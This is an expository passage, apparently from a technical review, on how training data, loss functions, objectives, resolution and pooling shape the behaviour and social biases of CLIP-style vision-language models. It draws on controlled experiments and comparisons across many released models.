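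The captions also have to mention the feature, directly or through words that go with it. In Lin and colleagues' BLIP experiment, three of the training sets had text in every image. Training on two of them made the model better at reading than training on random data did, but training on the third, whose captions repeated none of the words in the images, did not.

Finally, the feature has to help the model tell one caption from another within a batch. The softmax loss makes this precise. Take the part of the loss that asks which caption belongs to image *i*, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the model gives to caption *j*. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors to length one, training moves the image's embedding in the direction

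$$t\Big(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_{ij}\,y_j\Big)$$

This is the embedding of the true caption minus an average of all the caption embeddings in the batch, weighted toward the captions the model scores as most plausible. Whatever the plausible captions have in common cancels out.

Suppose the image is the cover of *Emma*, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the captions "Emma, paperback" and "Persuasion, paperback". If we treat each word as a separate direction in the embedding space, "paperback" has a weight of 1 − 1 = 0 in the bracket, "Emma" has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and "Persuasion" has 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. This step moves the image's embedding towards "Emma" and away from "Persuasion", but teaches the model nothing about paperbacks. If the other caption were "Red bicycle", both "Emma" and "paperback" would have a weight of 0.5.

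The formula also explains how an easy clue can keep a model from learning others. Once the printed title raises the probability of the right caption to 0.99, the bracket is close to zero, and the picture on the cover has little further influence on the model. Ki and Chung (2026) saw this effect in *INFCLIP* when they tried to score the usefulness of training examples with a fully trained CLIP model. The model's probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that the signal vanished, and they had to lower *t* from 100 to 10 to recover it.

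One study scored image-caption pairs, giving high scores to those that match well, resemble the target task and have distinctive content. Removing the top-scoring 10 per cent from a set of 3 million pairs and retraining CLIP reduced ImageNet accuracy from 16.4 to 9.2 per cent, while removing a random 10 per cent reduced it only to 15.0. A small part of the data can therefore have a large effect on what a model recognises, but the score combines distinctiveness with resemblance to ImageNet, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. None of the experiments in this section varied which captions shared a batch, so the role of the batch is inferred from the formula for CLIP's loss and was not tested directly.

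A change of data can alter the profile without changing the average because training has a fixed budget. If more of the examples are book covers, fewer are birds. Let $w_k$ be the weight of task *k* in a benchmark and $\Delta_k$ the change in its score. The change in the average is

$$\Delta_{\text{average}}=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k$$

Gains and losses can cancel in an average, as they nearly did for the two DataComp filters with averages of 45.8 and 46.6 per cent. A trait that no task tests doesn't affect the average. ImageNet's photographs seldom contain misleading words, so the filter based on resemblance to ImageNet and the one based on CLIP scores could produce models that differ by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by 20 points on images with misleading words.

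### What small runs can miss

Most of these experiments used between half a million and 15 million pairs, whereas the models that Boisnard compared learned from hundreds of millions or billions. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their results should hold with more data, because effective robustness hardly changes with the amount of data drawn from one source, but that argument doesn't extend to every trait. DataComp's medium-scale models, with a ViT-B/32 and 128 million examples, were about 90 per cent accurate on the sticky-note photographs whether or not the word was visible, and the filter made almost no difference. The 20-point gap appeared with ten times as many examples and smaller patches, so testing the filters only at medium scale would have missed it.

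Repeated runs are also rare. The sticky-note comparison includes only one model per scale for each DataComp filter. Earlier work with adapted CLIP models found standard deviations of up to about 5 points on single tasks. If that applied here, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. A 20-point gap would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the one-to-three-point differences among the four most resistant models could easily be noise.

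Almost all the CLIP runs used the softmax loss. Three datasets ranked in the same order for CLIP and MaMMUT, which is some evidence that data effects persist when the objective changes, but MaMMUT keeps the softmax loss and adds another to it. None of these studies compared datasets under the sigmoid loss, so they can't show whether parrot captions affect a sigmoid model more or less strongly than a softmax model.

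## Training runs that change the objective or the architecture

SigLIP is the only model in Boisnard's audit with a sigmoid loss, so the loss is an obvious possible cause whenever SigLIP gives an unusual answer. Zhai and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss in 2023, when they introduced the model.

### Softmax and sigmoid on the same data

They trained pairs of models on the English part of WebLI, one model with each loss. Every model had a ViT-B/16 image encoder and a text encoder of matching size, and processed at most 16 tokens of each caption. The table gives zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, after 3 billion and 9 billion training examples.

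| Batch size | Sigmoid, 3 billion | Softmax, 3 billion | Sigmoid, 9 billion | Softmax, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 51.5 | 47.7 | – | – |
| 4,000 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 66.6 |
| 8,000 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 69.4 |
| 16,000 | – | – | 72.3 | 71.7 |
| 32,000 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| 98,000 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| 307,000 | – | – | 71.6 | 72.6 |

With batches of 512, the sigmoid loss led by nearly four points. The lead shrank as batches grew, and beyond 32,000 the softmax loss was slightly ahead. With each loss at its best batch size, sigmoid scored 73.4 and softmax 73.2. Zhai and colleagues also ran the shorter training five times with each loss, at a batch size of 32,000. The sigmoid runs averaged 70.1 and the softmax runs 69.9, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. Switching to a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, raised the sigmoid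 average to 70.3, a gain as large as the difference between the two losses.

The gap between the released models is much larger. SigLIP Large scores 80.5 per cent on ImageNet and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 75.5, although both were trained with batches of about 32,000. If the half-point gap at that batch size carries over to larger models, the loss explains about a tenth of SigLIP's lead, and the rest must come from WebLI, the longer training, the larger text encoder or other differences. Results from Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that the loss matters even less. They trained both kinds of model on DataComp-1B at many sizes and found that sigmoid models improved with added computation at the same rate as softmax models, or slightly more slowly.

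Both comparisons use ImageNet accuracy rather than recognition profiles. In one of the 2023 experiments, Zhai and colleagues corrupted a growing share of the training data by replacing images with noise, replacing captions with random tokens, or shuffling captions among images. The sigmoid model's advantage grew as more of the data was corrupted. The effect of the objective may therefore depend on the data, with the loss mattering more on a badly captioned collection than on a clean one.

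Batch size can change a model's profile far more than the choice of loss changed ImageNet accuracy. Zhai and colleagues trained multilingual SigLIP models on 30 billion examples each and measured how often a caption search returned the right image first. Raising the batch size from 32,000 to 240,000 hardly changed ImageNet accuracy (from 73.2 to 73.1 per cent) or the success rate of English searches (from 46.2 to 46.6 per cent), but the rate fell from 32.5 to 23.7 per cent in Chinese and from 31.3 to 18.5 per cent in Japanese. An audit based only on ImageNet would have missed these drops. Each result comes from a single run, and the larger batches also meant fewer updates.

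### What each loss teaches about an image

The formulas help explain why the two losses give such similar results. The first line below is the softmax loss's update to an image's embedding, given earlier, with the true caption's weight separated out. The second is its sigmoid counterpart:

$$\text{softmax:}\quad t\Big((1-p_{ii})\,y_i-\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\,y_j\Big)$$

$$\text{sigmoid:}\quad t\Big((1-q_{ii})\,y_i-\sum_{j\neq i}q_{ij}\,y_j\Big)$$

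Here $p_{ij}$ is the softmax probability of caption *j* among all the captions in the batch, and $q_{ij}$ is the sigmoid model's probability that image *i* and caption *j* belong together. Both losses push hardest against the wrong captions with the highest scores. Zhai and colleagues confirmed their importance in a sigmoid model with a pretrained, frozen image encoder. Accuracy hardly fell when they kept only the highest-scoring mismatches in each batch, but training failed when they kept only the lowest-scoring ones.

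Under the softmax loss, the weights on the wrong captions add up to exactly $1-p_{ii}$ for each image, so anything that all the captions share cancels. Under the sigmoid loss, the learned bias *b* balances the weights on the correct and wrong captions only on average over a batch.

In the earlier *Emma* cover example, the softmax loss gave no training signal for "paperback" because both captions contained the word. If a sigmoid model gives "Emma, paperback" a probability of 0.5 and "Persuasion, paperback" a probability of 0.2, the weight on "paperback" is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the image's embedding moves a little towards that word. Sigmoid training could therefore preserve more of what an image shares with others in its batch. This prediction follows from the formulas, and the ImageNet comparisons do not test it.

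Lee and colleagues also worked out which final arrangements of embeddings each loss favours. In the simplified case described earlier, with at least as many dimensions as pairs, they found that the two losses favour different arrangements only when *t* is low. When *t* is extremely low, the sigmoid loss favours a useless arrangement, with all the images at one point and all the captions at the opposite point.

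Real models have about a thousand dimensions and billions of pairs. Bangachev and colleagues covered that case, and their single-threshold condition for the sigmoid loss can be written with a threshold *r* and a margin *m*:

$$x_i\cdot y_i\ \ge\ r+m\quad\text{for every true pair},\qquad x_i\cdot y_j\ \le\ r-m\quad\text{for every mismatched pair}$$

Any such arrangement gives perfect search results, and a larger margin lets a search tolerate larger errors. In the experiments, ordinary training converged to a threshold *r* near zero.

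Many arrangements satisfy these inequalities. Some place a photograph of an African mask nearer to "political engaged" and others place it nearer to "apolitical neutral", because neither phrase has to be a caption in the training data. The theory explains why SigLIP's cosines lie where they do, but not why a sigmoid model would score masks as more political than a softmax model does.

### Image-only training on CLIP's images

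A more drastic change of objective is to train without captions. Developers who attach an image encoder to a language model have usually chosen a CLIP-style encoder, partly because image-only models did badly on questions about text and charts. DINOv2, the successor of DINO, scored 21 on such questions, compared with 37 for a large MetaCLIP model and 40 for a SigLIP model. The gap could come from the captions, which researchers often credited with teaching an encoder about meaning, or from the data, since DINOv2 learned from 142 million curated images and the CLIP models from billions of web images.

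Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, tested this by training both methods on the same 2 billion MetaCLIP pairs. Their Web-DINO models used DINOv2's method and were trained on the images without the captions. The vision transformers ranged from 1 to 7 billion parameters. To test each encoder, the team froze it, connected it to the same language model, Llama 3, and trained the combination to answer questions about images. The sixteen benchmarks fall into four groups of four, with scores out of 100. "Vision-centred" questions depend on details such as counts, positions and depth.

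| Encoder | Images seen | Average | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 52.3 | 72.3 | 46.2 | 36.5 | 54.2 |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion | 2 billion | 49.0 | 71.1 | 46.1 | 23.3 | 55.6 |
| CLIP, 7 billion | 2 billion | 53.0 | 73.0 | 48.1 | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion | 2 billion | 53.9 | 74.3 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 61.5 |
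| Web-DINO, 7 billion | 8 billion | 55.2 | 74.5 | 48.0 | 39.4 | 59.1 |

At the smallest size, CLIP led by 3.3 points on average because it led by 13 points on text and charts. CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters while Web-DINO kept improving, and from 5 billion upwards Web-DINO had the higher average. At 7 billion parameters and 2 billion images, Web-DINO led by 6 points on vision-centred questions but still trailed by 4 on text and charts. Training on more images closed the gap on text and charts.

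Fan and colleagues then looked for the source of the reading ability. They used a small image-language model, SmolVLM2, to select training images that contained readable text. A light filter kept 50.3 per cent of the images, and a heavy one kept the 1.3 per cent that showed charts, tables or documents. All the models below have 2 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion images, counting repeats, so the heavily filtered set was repeated about 77 times.

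| Encoder | Share of images used | Average | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 53.0 | 72.2 | 48.8 | 36.1 | 55.0 |
| Web-DINO | 100% | 50.8 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 26.8 | 56.4 |
| Web-DINO | 50.3% | 53.4 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 33.2 | 55.6 |
| Web-DINO | 1.3% | 53.7 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 56.2 |

The heavy filter raised Web-DINO's score on text and charts by 13.6 points, past CLIP's, without using captions. Most of its lead over CLIP comes from a chart benchmark (47.5 against 32.8), and CLIP stayed ahead on a general reading test (32.9 against 29.4). The light filter's gain on knowledge questions is doubtful because it depends almost entirely on one mathematics benchmark. The paper's score for that benchmark, 31.40, is identical to the chart benchmark score in the same row and may be a copying error.

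These results suggest that much of an encoder's ability to read comes from the training images rather than the captions. An encoder can learn to represent printed words without language supervision if it sees enough of them. However, the data do not fully explain the results. The released DINOv2, trained on curated images, and the smallest Web-DINO, trained on web images, have about the same number of parameters and processed about the same number of images. Their averages at the same resolution are nearly equal, 49.3 and 49.0, so replacing curated images with web images gained nothing overall at that size.

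Models trained on web images improved with size. Web-DINO's average rose from 49.0 at 1 billion parameters to 52.8 at 5 billion. When Fan and colleagues trained on ImageNet instead, the average stayed at about 46 at every size. The gap between the two datasets therefore grew from 2.6 points to about 6.5, which is an interaction between data and model size. The ImageNet runs processed only about a fifth as many images, which may account for part of the gap.

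Several features of the experiment favour either CLIP or the image-only models. Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the filtered images, so the last row of the table differs from CLIP's row in both data and objective. They took the settings for each method from its largest published model, and CLIP might have kept improving with settings tuned for 7 billion parameters. Language also influenced the image-only training, because MetaCLIP's builders had chosen the images by matching their captions against search queries, and SmolVLM2 had learned from text.

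The finding also seems to conflict with the parrot-caption experiments, in which a model learned to read from images of text only when the captions repeated the words. Both results can hold if an image's usefulness for training depends on the objective. A caption-based loss rewards only what helps predict the caption, so a model can ignore printed words that the caption never mentions. With an image-only loss, the model must recognise two altered views of the same picture, and letter shapes can help with that whatever the caption says. The two studies used different tests and very different amounts of data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

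Models trained with different image-only objectives also perform differently. Fan and colleagues trained masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, on the same images. At 5 billion parameters, these scored 32.7 on text and charts and 56.6 on vision-centred questions, compared with 30.2 and 59.8 for Web-DINO.

Captions still have effects that this experiment could not show. In the matched comparison of CLIP and DINO on 10 million images, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that CLIP represented as similar and DINO did not. The top pairs shared an object category or printed text. An image-only model also has no text encoder, so it can't be used to place an artwork on an axis such as "apolitical to political" until further training connects it to language. Any associations it then shows come partly from that training.

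### Writing captions instead of matching them

A third kind of objective, captioning, trains a model to write an image's caption word by word, without using mismatched image-caption pairs. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a captioning model, Cap, on DataComp-1B and found that it did worse than CLIP at zero-shot classification on ImageNet.

Part of this deficit comes from the test method. Cap produces no text embeddings, so it classifies an image by computing the probability of each label as a caption. MaMMUT, which is trained both to match images with text and to write captions, can be tested either way, and it scored much higher with embeddings than with caption probabilities. A captioning encoder may therefore contain information that zero-shot classification does not extract. *OpenVision 2* (2025), which trained encoders for use with language models on the captioning loss alone, concludes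 that this works and is often preferable to contrastive training.

*Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026), a controlled study of chest X-rays, compared captioning with two contrastive objectives, softmax and sigmoid, applying them to whole images or to parts of them. With whole images, captioning was significantly better than both contrastive objectives on every measure for one large collection of X-rays. When captioning and contrastive training were combined, the better arrangement depended on the measure. In answering questions about single X-rays, contrastive training on parts with captioning on whole images scored 28.5 on one measure of matching wording, against 24.1 for the reverse combination. The reverse combination scored higher on a measure of clinical content, 22.2 to 20.6. The study concludes that captioning and contrastive learning can't be judged separately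 from the spatial scale at which they are applied.

Such different objectives are also harder to compare fairly than two contrastive losses. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trains the same encoder with a contrastive objective, two captioning objectives and Web-DINO's image-only objective, all on MetaCLIP data. It compares the models after each has used the same amount of computation, and repeats the comparison at half, twice and four times that amount. At equal computation, the contrastive and image-only models have trained on different numbers of examples. Fan and colleagues instead matched the number of images. Either choice is defensible, but matching images favors methods that need more computation per image.

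### When the better objective depends on scale

Matching at a single amount of computation would not have been enough for CLIP and MaMMUT, whose order reversed as the runs grew. To locate the reversal on DataComp-1B, Nezhurina and colleagues used up to 15 combinations of network size and patch size and 11 lengths of training, from 1.28 million to 3 billion examples. They then fitted a curve to the best error rate at each amount of computation *C*:

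$$\text{error}(C)=A\,(C+B)^{-\alpha}+E$$

*E* is the error that remains however large the model becomes, *A* sets the initial size of the rest of the error, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks. *B* matters only for very small runs. For ImageNet, the fit on DataComp gives *A* = 57.9, α = 0.227 and *E* = 0.111 for CLIP, and *A* = 80.0, α = 0.233 and *E* = 0.076 for MaMMUT. MaMMUT starts with more error, but its error falls slightly faster and levels off at a lower value.

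With 10¹⁰ gigaflops (billions of arithmetic operations) of training compute, CLIP's accuracy on the fitted curves is about 58 per cent and MaMMUT's is about 55. At 10¹¹, roughly what a CLIP ViT-L/14 needs to train on 600 million examples, both are at about 70.5. At 2 × 10¹², MaMMUT leads by two points. Repeating the runs at 10¹⁰ with more seeds would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion that CLIP is also more accurate for large models.

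Whether CLIP's or MaMMUT's objective did better depended on both scale and task. On ImageNet and image search, their curves crossed between about 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ gigaflops, whether the models were trained on DataComp-1B, the re-released LAION-2B or the DFN set. The DFN runs stop at about the crossing point, so MaMMUT's lead beyond it on that dataset is an extrapolation. When the models were fine-tuned to label every pixel of a picture, the curves crossed much earlier, near 10⁹ gigaflops. Between those two points, MaMMUT was better at labelling pixels and CLIP was better at naming objects.

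Nezhurina and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not directly measure how much results vary with the random seed. The consistent pattern across so many runs partly makes up for this. The predictions for large models are less certain. After 12.8 billion examples from DataComp-1B, MaMMUT reached 80.3 per cent and CLIP 79.2, a lead of 1.1 points instead of the 2.4 predicted from the curves. The team attributes MaMMUT's shortfall to repetition, because training went through the same 1.4 billion pairs about nine times and the predictions assume fresh data.

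### Convolutional networks, transformers and text encoders

When data and objective are fixed, architecture seems to matter little for many traits. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels through small filters, while transformers can combine information from any patches of the image. Shkolnikov (2026) used frozen embeddings from one large network of each type, both trained as ordinary classifiers on ImageNet, to predict the joint angles of photographed hands. The convolutional network's embeddings explained 40.5 per cent of the variation in the angles, and the transformer's explained 37.9 per cent. Training the convolutional network on a larger version of ImageNet added 5 percentage points, about twice the difference between the architectures.

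Five encoders of other kinds, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv3, all explained about 55 per cent. Shkolnikov concludes that the training objective matters more than the architecture. But those encoders were also trained on different, much larger datasets, so the 15-point gap could come from the data. The comparison does rule out network type alone as the explanation.

The text encoder also has a modest effect on average performance. Cui and colleagues found that a smaller one reduced the compute needed to train CLIP without much loss in performance. How a model connects its text network to the image can matter more. CoCa and MaMMUT use the same contrastive and captioning losses, but CoCa has separate networks for encoding and writing text, while MaMMUT uses one network for both. On DataComp-1B, MaMMUT overtook CoCa at equal compute. None of these experiments measured finer traits, such as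 which words a model associates with an image.

### Resolution and patch size

Doubling a vision transformer's input resolution or halving its patch size quadruples the number of patches, so each patch covers a quarter as much of the scene.

Zhai and colleagues released SigLIP Base at several resolutions, all with 16-pixel patches. They first trained the model at 256 pixels, then trained each of the other versions on 5 billion more examples at its own resolution, so the 224-pixel and 512-pixel versions were trained on the same number of examples. Going from 224 to 512 pixels raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2 to 79.2 per cent, and on objects in odd positions from 70.7 to 74.7 per cent. These gains are several times larger than the effect of changing the loss at ordinary batch sizes, although the larger images require far more computation.

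Resolution affects reading much more strongly. Fan and colleagues briefly trained their largest Web-DINO further at higher resolution. Its score on text and charts rose from 39.4 at 224 pixels to 55.1 at 518 pixels, while its scores in the other three groups changed by less than two points and its ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 86.5 per cent. A SigLIP model gained 14 points on text and charts between 224 and 384 pixels. DINOv2 gained nothing, scoring about 21 at both 224 and 518 pixels. Sharper images of text evidently help an encoder little if its training never taught it to read, so the effect of resolution depends on the data.

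Resolution is therefore a possible confound in Boisnard's audit, where the SigLIP model takes larger input images than the other two. Any score that depends on lettering could change with resolution alone, and the brightness score for Kosuth's neon works may be one of these. Testing SigLIP's 256-pixel and 384-pixel versions on the same artworks would be an easy check.

### Pooling and the bias towards the centre

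Pooling combines the vectors of all the patches into one embedding. Its effect depends on where in the picture the relevant information lies. In Shkolnikov's tests, an average of DINOv2's patch vectors predicted 53 per cent of the variation in the angle of people's heads. Learned weights, which let some patches count more than others, raised this to 89 per cent. The heads filled only part of each picture, so averaging had mixed in information from the background. Learned weights gave no benefit for objects that filled the frame.

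*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in CLIP. Each model saw photographs of a small object on, under or beside a table or chair, and chose between four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both, or something absent. The correct answer was always "both". Objects on the furniture were near the centre of the picture, while those under or beside it were further out. All 17 models were less accurate when the object was under or beside the furniture. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models in per cent.

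| Model | Near the centre | Off-centre | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 |
| SigLIP, 512 pixels | 97.1 | 69.6 | 27.5 |

The smaller OpenCLIP model scored 10.5 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so it systematically chose a wrong answer, such as "a chair" for a chair with a pot beside it. Objects under furniture might also be harder to see, but the gap remained when Chew and colleagues controlled for this by pasting small pictures of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds, either in the middle or around the edge.

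Information about objects near the edge of a picture seems to disappear during pooling. CLIP's vision transformer pools the patch vectors into an extra vector, using learned attention weights. In the example pictures, this vector drew mostly on the centre, while the patch vectors still contained information about the objects near the edge. The team also broke down the final embeddings into weighted sums of word embeddings. For a picture of a dog and a table, "dog" was among the words with the most weight when the dog was in the middle, but not when it was near the edge.

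Another model located the objects, and drawing red boxes around them raised OpenCLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on off-centre objects from 46.0 to 56.5 per cent but lowered its accuracy on objects near the centre from 87.6 to 81.0. With the boxes, OpenAI's larger model did not improve on off-centre objects, and its smaller one got 10 points worse. Chew and colleagues found a second remedy more consistent. It stops the extra vector from attending to itself and multiplies its attention to every patch by the same factor, so the patches as a whole contribute more, but the centre keeps its advantage over the edge.

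Knowing where the loss occurs does not establish its cause. OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 have the same architecture and pooling, yet one model's gap is more than twice the other's, so data or training must strongly affect the size of the bias. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and captions tend to describe it, which would teach a model to favor the center. SigLIP shows the bias too, although it has no extra vector and pools its patches through a separate attention layer. Isolating the role of pooling would require training CLIP on the same data with different pooling steps, and then on pictures cropped so that the main subject is often near an edge.

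Off-centre details matter in an audit of art because a painter may put an important figure in a corner. Standard OpenCLIP preprocessing crops each picture to its central square, so a painting twice as wide as it is high loses half its area before it reaches the encoder. Padding the picture to a square instead would keep the whole composition, and moving the painting within the padding would show how much each model's score depends on its position.

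## Comparisons across many released models

Developers have released well over a hundred CLIP-style models, far more than a university group could afford to train. A few pairs differ in little except their data, and the full collection is large enough for statistical analysis, although nobody planned the models as an experiment.

### OpenAI's data against LAION's

The most closely matched pairs consist of an OpenAI model and an OpenCLIP model of the same size trained on LAION-400M. Their training datasets are about the same size, and both models use the softmax loss. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) used two such pairs to study how the data source affects the labels a model gives to people.

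One of their test sets was a part of FairFace, 10,954 face portraits with about equal numbers for every combination of gender and race. The other was PATA, 4,934 photographs of people in settings such as offices and laboratories. The models picked the best-matching text for each picture from lists that included crime-related labels and unflattering adjectives. To measure how unevenly a label fell on two groups, the researchers divided the difference between the groups' rates by the lower rate:

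$$S=\frac{p_{\text{high}}-p_{\text{low}}}{p_{\text{low}}}$$

A model that labels 12 per cent of one group as criminal and 8 per cent of another has a skew of 0.5. The table gives the skews for crime-related labels and the share of all pictures that got such a label. The skews for race are averages over all pairs of racial groups.

| Photographs | Model | Gender skew | Racial skew | Labelled criminal |
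|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| FairFace | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% |
| FairFace | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| FairFace | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3% |
| PATA | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 1.09 | 3.59 | 3% |
| PATA | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.86 | 0.69 | 8% |
| PATA | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.20 | 1.54 | 5% |
| PATA | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.10 | 2.18 | 8% |

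In Al Sahili and colleagues' figures, OpenCLIP has the higher gender skew in three of the four pairs and the lower racial skew in three. In their abstract, they state the reverse, that LAION's data improved gender fairness and increased racial skew.

The effect of model size also depends on the data source. On FairFace, moving from the small network to the large one cut the gender skew from 1.19 to 0.23 with OpenAI's data but raised it from 0.45 to 2.18 with LAION's.

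A high skew doesn't always mean a large gap in percentage points. The large OpenCLIP model gave crime-related labels to only 3 per cent of the FairFace portraits, so a gender skew of 2.18 corresponds to rates of about 1.4 and 4.6 per cent for the two genders. For the large OpenAI model, a skew of 0.23 at an overall rate of 13 per cent corresponds to 11.7 and 14.3 per cent. The gap is about 3 points in both models, but the skew is higher for OpenCLIP because it applies these labels less often.

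Each row comes from a single trained model, so some of these differences could come from the random seed. The study also used 336-pixel images for the large models. That size suits OpenAI's 336-pixel version but not the standard OpenCLIP model, which trained on 224-pixel images.

Comparisons of data sources are more reliable when they include more models. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested 51 CLIP models, some trained on OpenAI's WIT and others on LAION subsets of 80 million to 2 billion pairs. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's test photographs for unusual features such as pose, shape or background. For each feature, they plotted each model's accuracy on the affected pictures against its overall accuracy, much as Fang and colleagues did to measure effective robustness.

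The WIT and LAION models fell along separate lines. LAION models handled unusual shapes better, while WIT models did better with unusual backgrounds and poses. Models trained on the three LAION subsets followed the same line, even though the largest subset has 25 times as many pairs as the smallest, so dataset size is unlikely to explain the gap between sources.

Tu and colleagues also corrected the claim, based mostly on WIT models, that CLIP's confidence matches its accuracy unusually well. They found that models trained on LAION's 80 million pairs did much worse on this than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. But every WIT model comes from OpenAI, so the separate lines could reflect OpenAI's training methods as well as its data.

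### 131 models and 26 association tests

Ghate and colleagues tried to separate such influences with statistics. They measured associations between groups and pleasantness in 131 CLIP-style models, which between them used 26 datasets and 55 architectures. Their tests descend from the Implicit Association Test in psychology. Let *X* and *Y* be two sets of pictures, say flowers and insects, and let *A* and *B* be sets of pleasant and unpleasant texts. Each picture *w* gets a score

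$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the test compares the two sets of pictures:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

The score *s* is an axis score with many texts at each end. If flowers average 0.03, insects average 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.016, the effect size *d* is 1.25. Shifting or rescaling a model's scores doesn't change *d*, so the measure avoids the main flaw in Boisnard's percentages. It also depends less on any one phrase, because the pleasant and unpleasant ends each combine 25 words in six sentence templates.

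Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests, covering flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, race, gender and age, with images or texts on either side of the comparison. Of the 3,406 resulting effect sizes, 79 per cent were in the direction usual among people. The average effect size was 1.34 for flowers over insects, 0.25 for race and close to zero for age. The models tended to associate pleasantness with older people in pictures but with names and words for the young in text. Results for age and race varied more than those for flowers.

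They then fitted a regression, in which *i* stands for an individual result and *j* for a group of tests of the same kind:

$$d_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\,\text{architecture}+\beta_3\,\text{dataset}+\beta_4\log(\text{dataset size})+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The term $u_j$ lets each group have its own baseline and its own response to the two measures of size, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the unexplained remainder. Only the dataset had a significant effect. The coefficients below are differences in *d* from models trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million web pairs whose makers replaced people's names with a placeholder.

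| Dataset family | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 |
| CommonPool (DataComp's candidate pool) | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B (a mix of public sets) | 0.396 |
| WebLI | 0.387 |
| DataComp | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's WIT | 0.351 |
| LAION | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 |

Most of the effect comes from the difference between CC12M and the other datasets. Apart from DFN, the other families lie within 0.085 of one another. WIT and LAION differ by only 0.018, although Al Sahili and colleagues found large differences between models trained on them. Both results can be right, because a coefficient averaged over 26 tests hides opposing effects when a dataset raises one association and lowers another.

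Differences in capability may also explain part of the contrast with CC12M. A model has to recognise flowers and insects before it can associate one with pleasantness. Effect sizes rose with benchmark performance, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.69 on the flower and insect test and 0.71 to 0.82 on the instrument and weapon test. Models trained on only 12 million pairs are usually less capable, so they would tend to have smaller effect sizes even if their data were no fairer.

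DFN's high coefficient fits the link Ghate and colleagues report between filtering and bias, but DataComp's filtered set has a slightly lower coefficient than CommonPool. The significance tests also probably overstate the evidence, because the regression has no term for the individual model. It therefore treats the 26 results from one model as separate evidence about its dataset, even though they all come from the same training run.

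### Model size and misleading context

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models for a different kind of bias, the use of misleading context. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the models had to say whether a person was blonde. Few of the men are blonde, so gender could mislead the models. On UrbanCars, they had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could both point to the wrong answer. The researchers recorded worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the combination of class and context it handles worst.

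The table shows rank correlations between each property of the models and their results.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet but hardly better on UrbanCars, where the correlation between parameter count and score was 0.05. With a set of 80 other phrasings it was 0.19, so the exact figure depends on the wording. Models can rank very differently on the two tests. One SigLIP model scored 83.1 per cent on ImageNet and 86.4 per cent on UrbanCars, while a large MetaCLIP 2 model scored 83.0 and 31.2 per cent.

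One possible reason is that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. When background and object both matched the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52. When both conflicted with it, the correlation fell to 0.16. The correlation between training-set size and accuracy was almost the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

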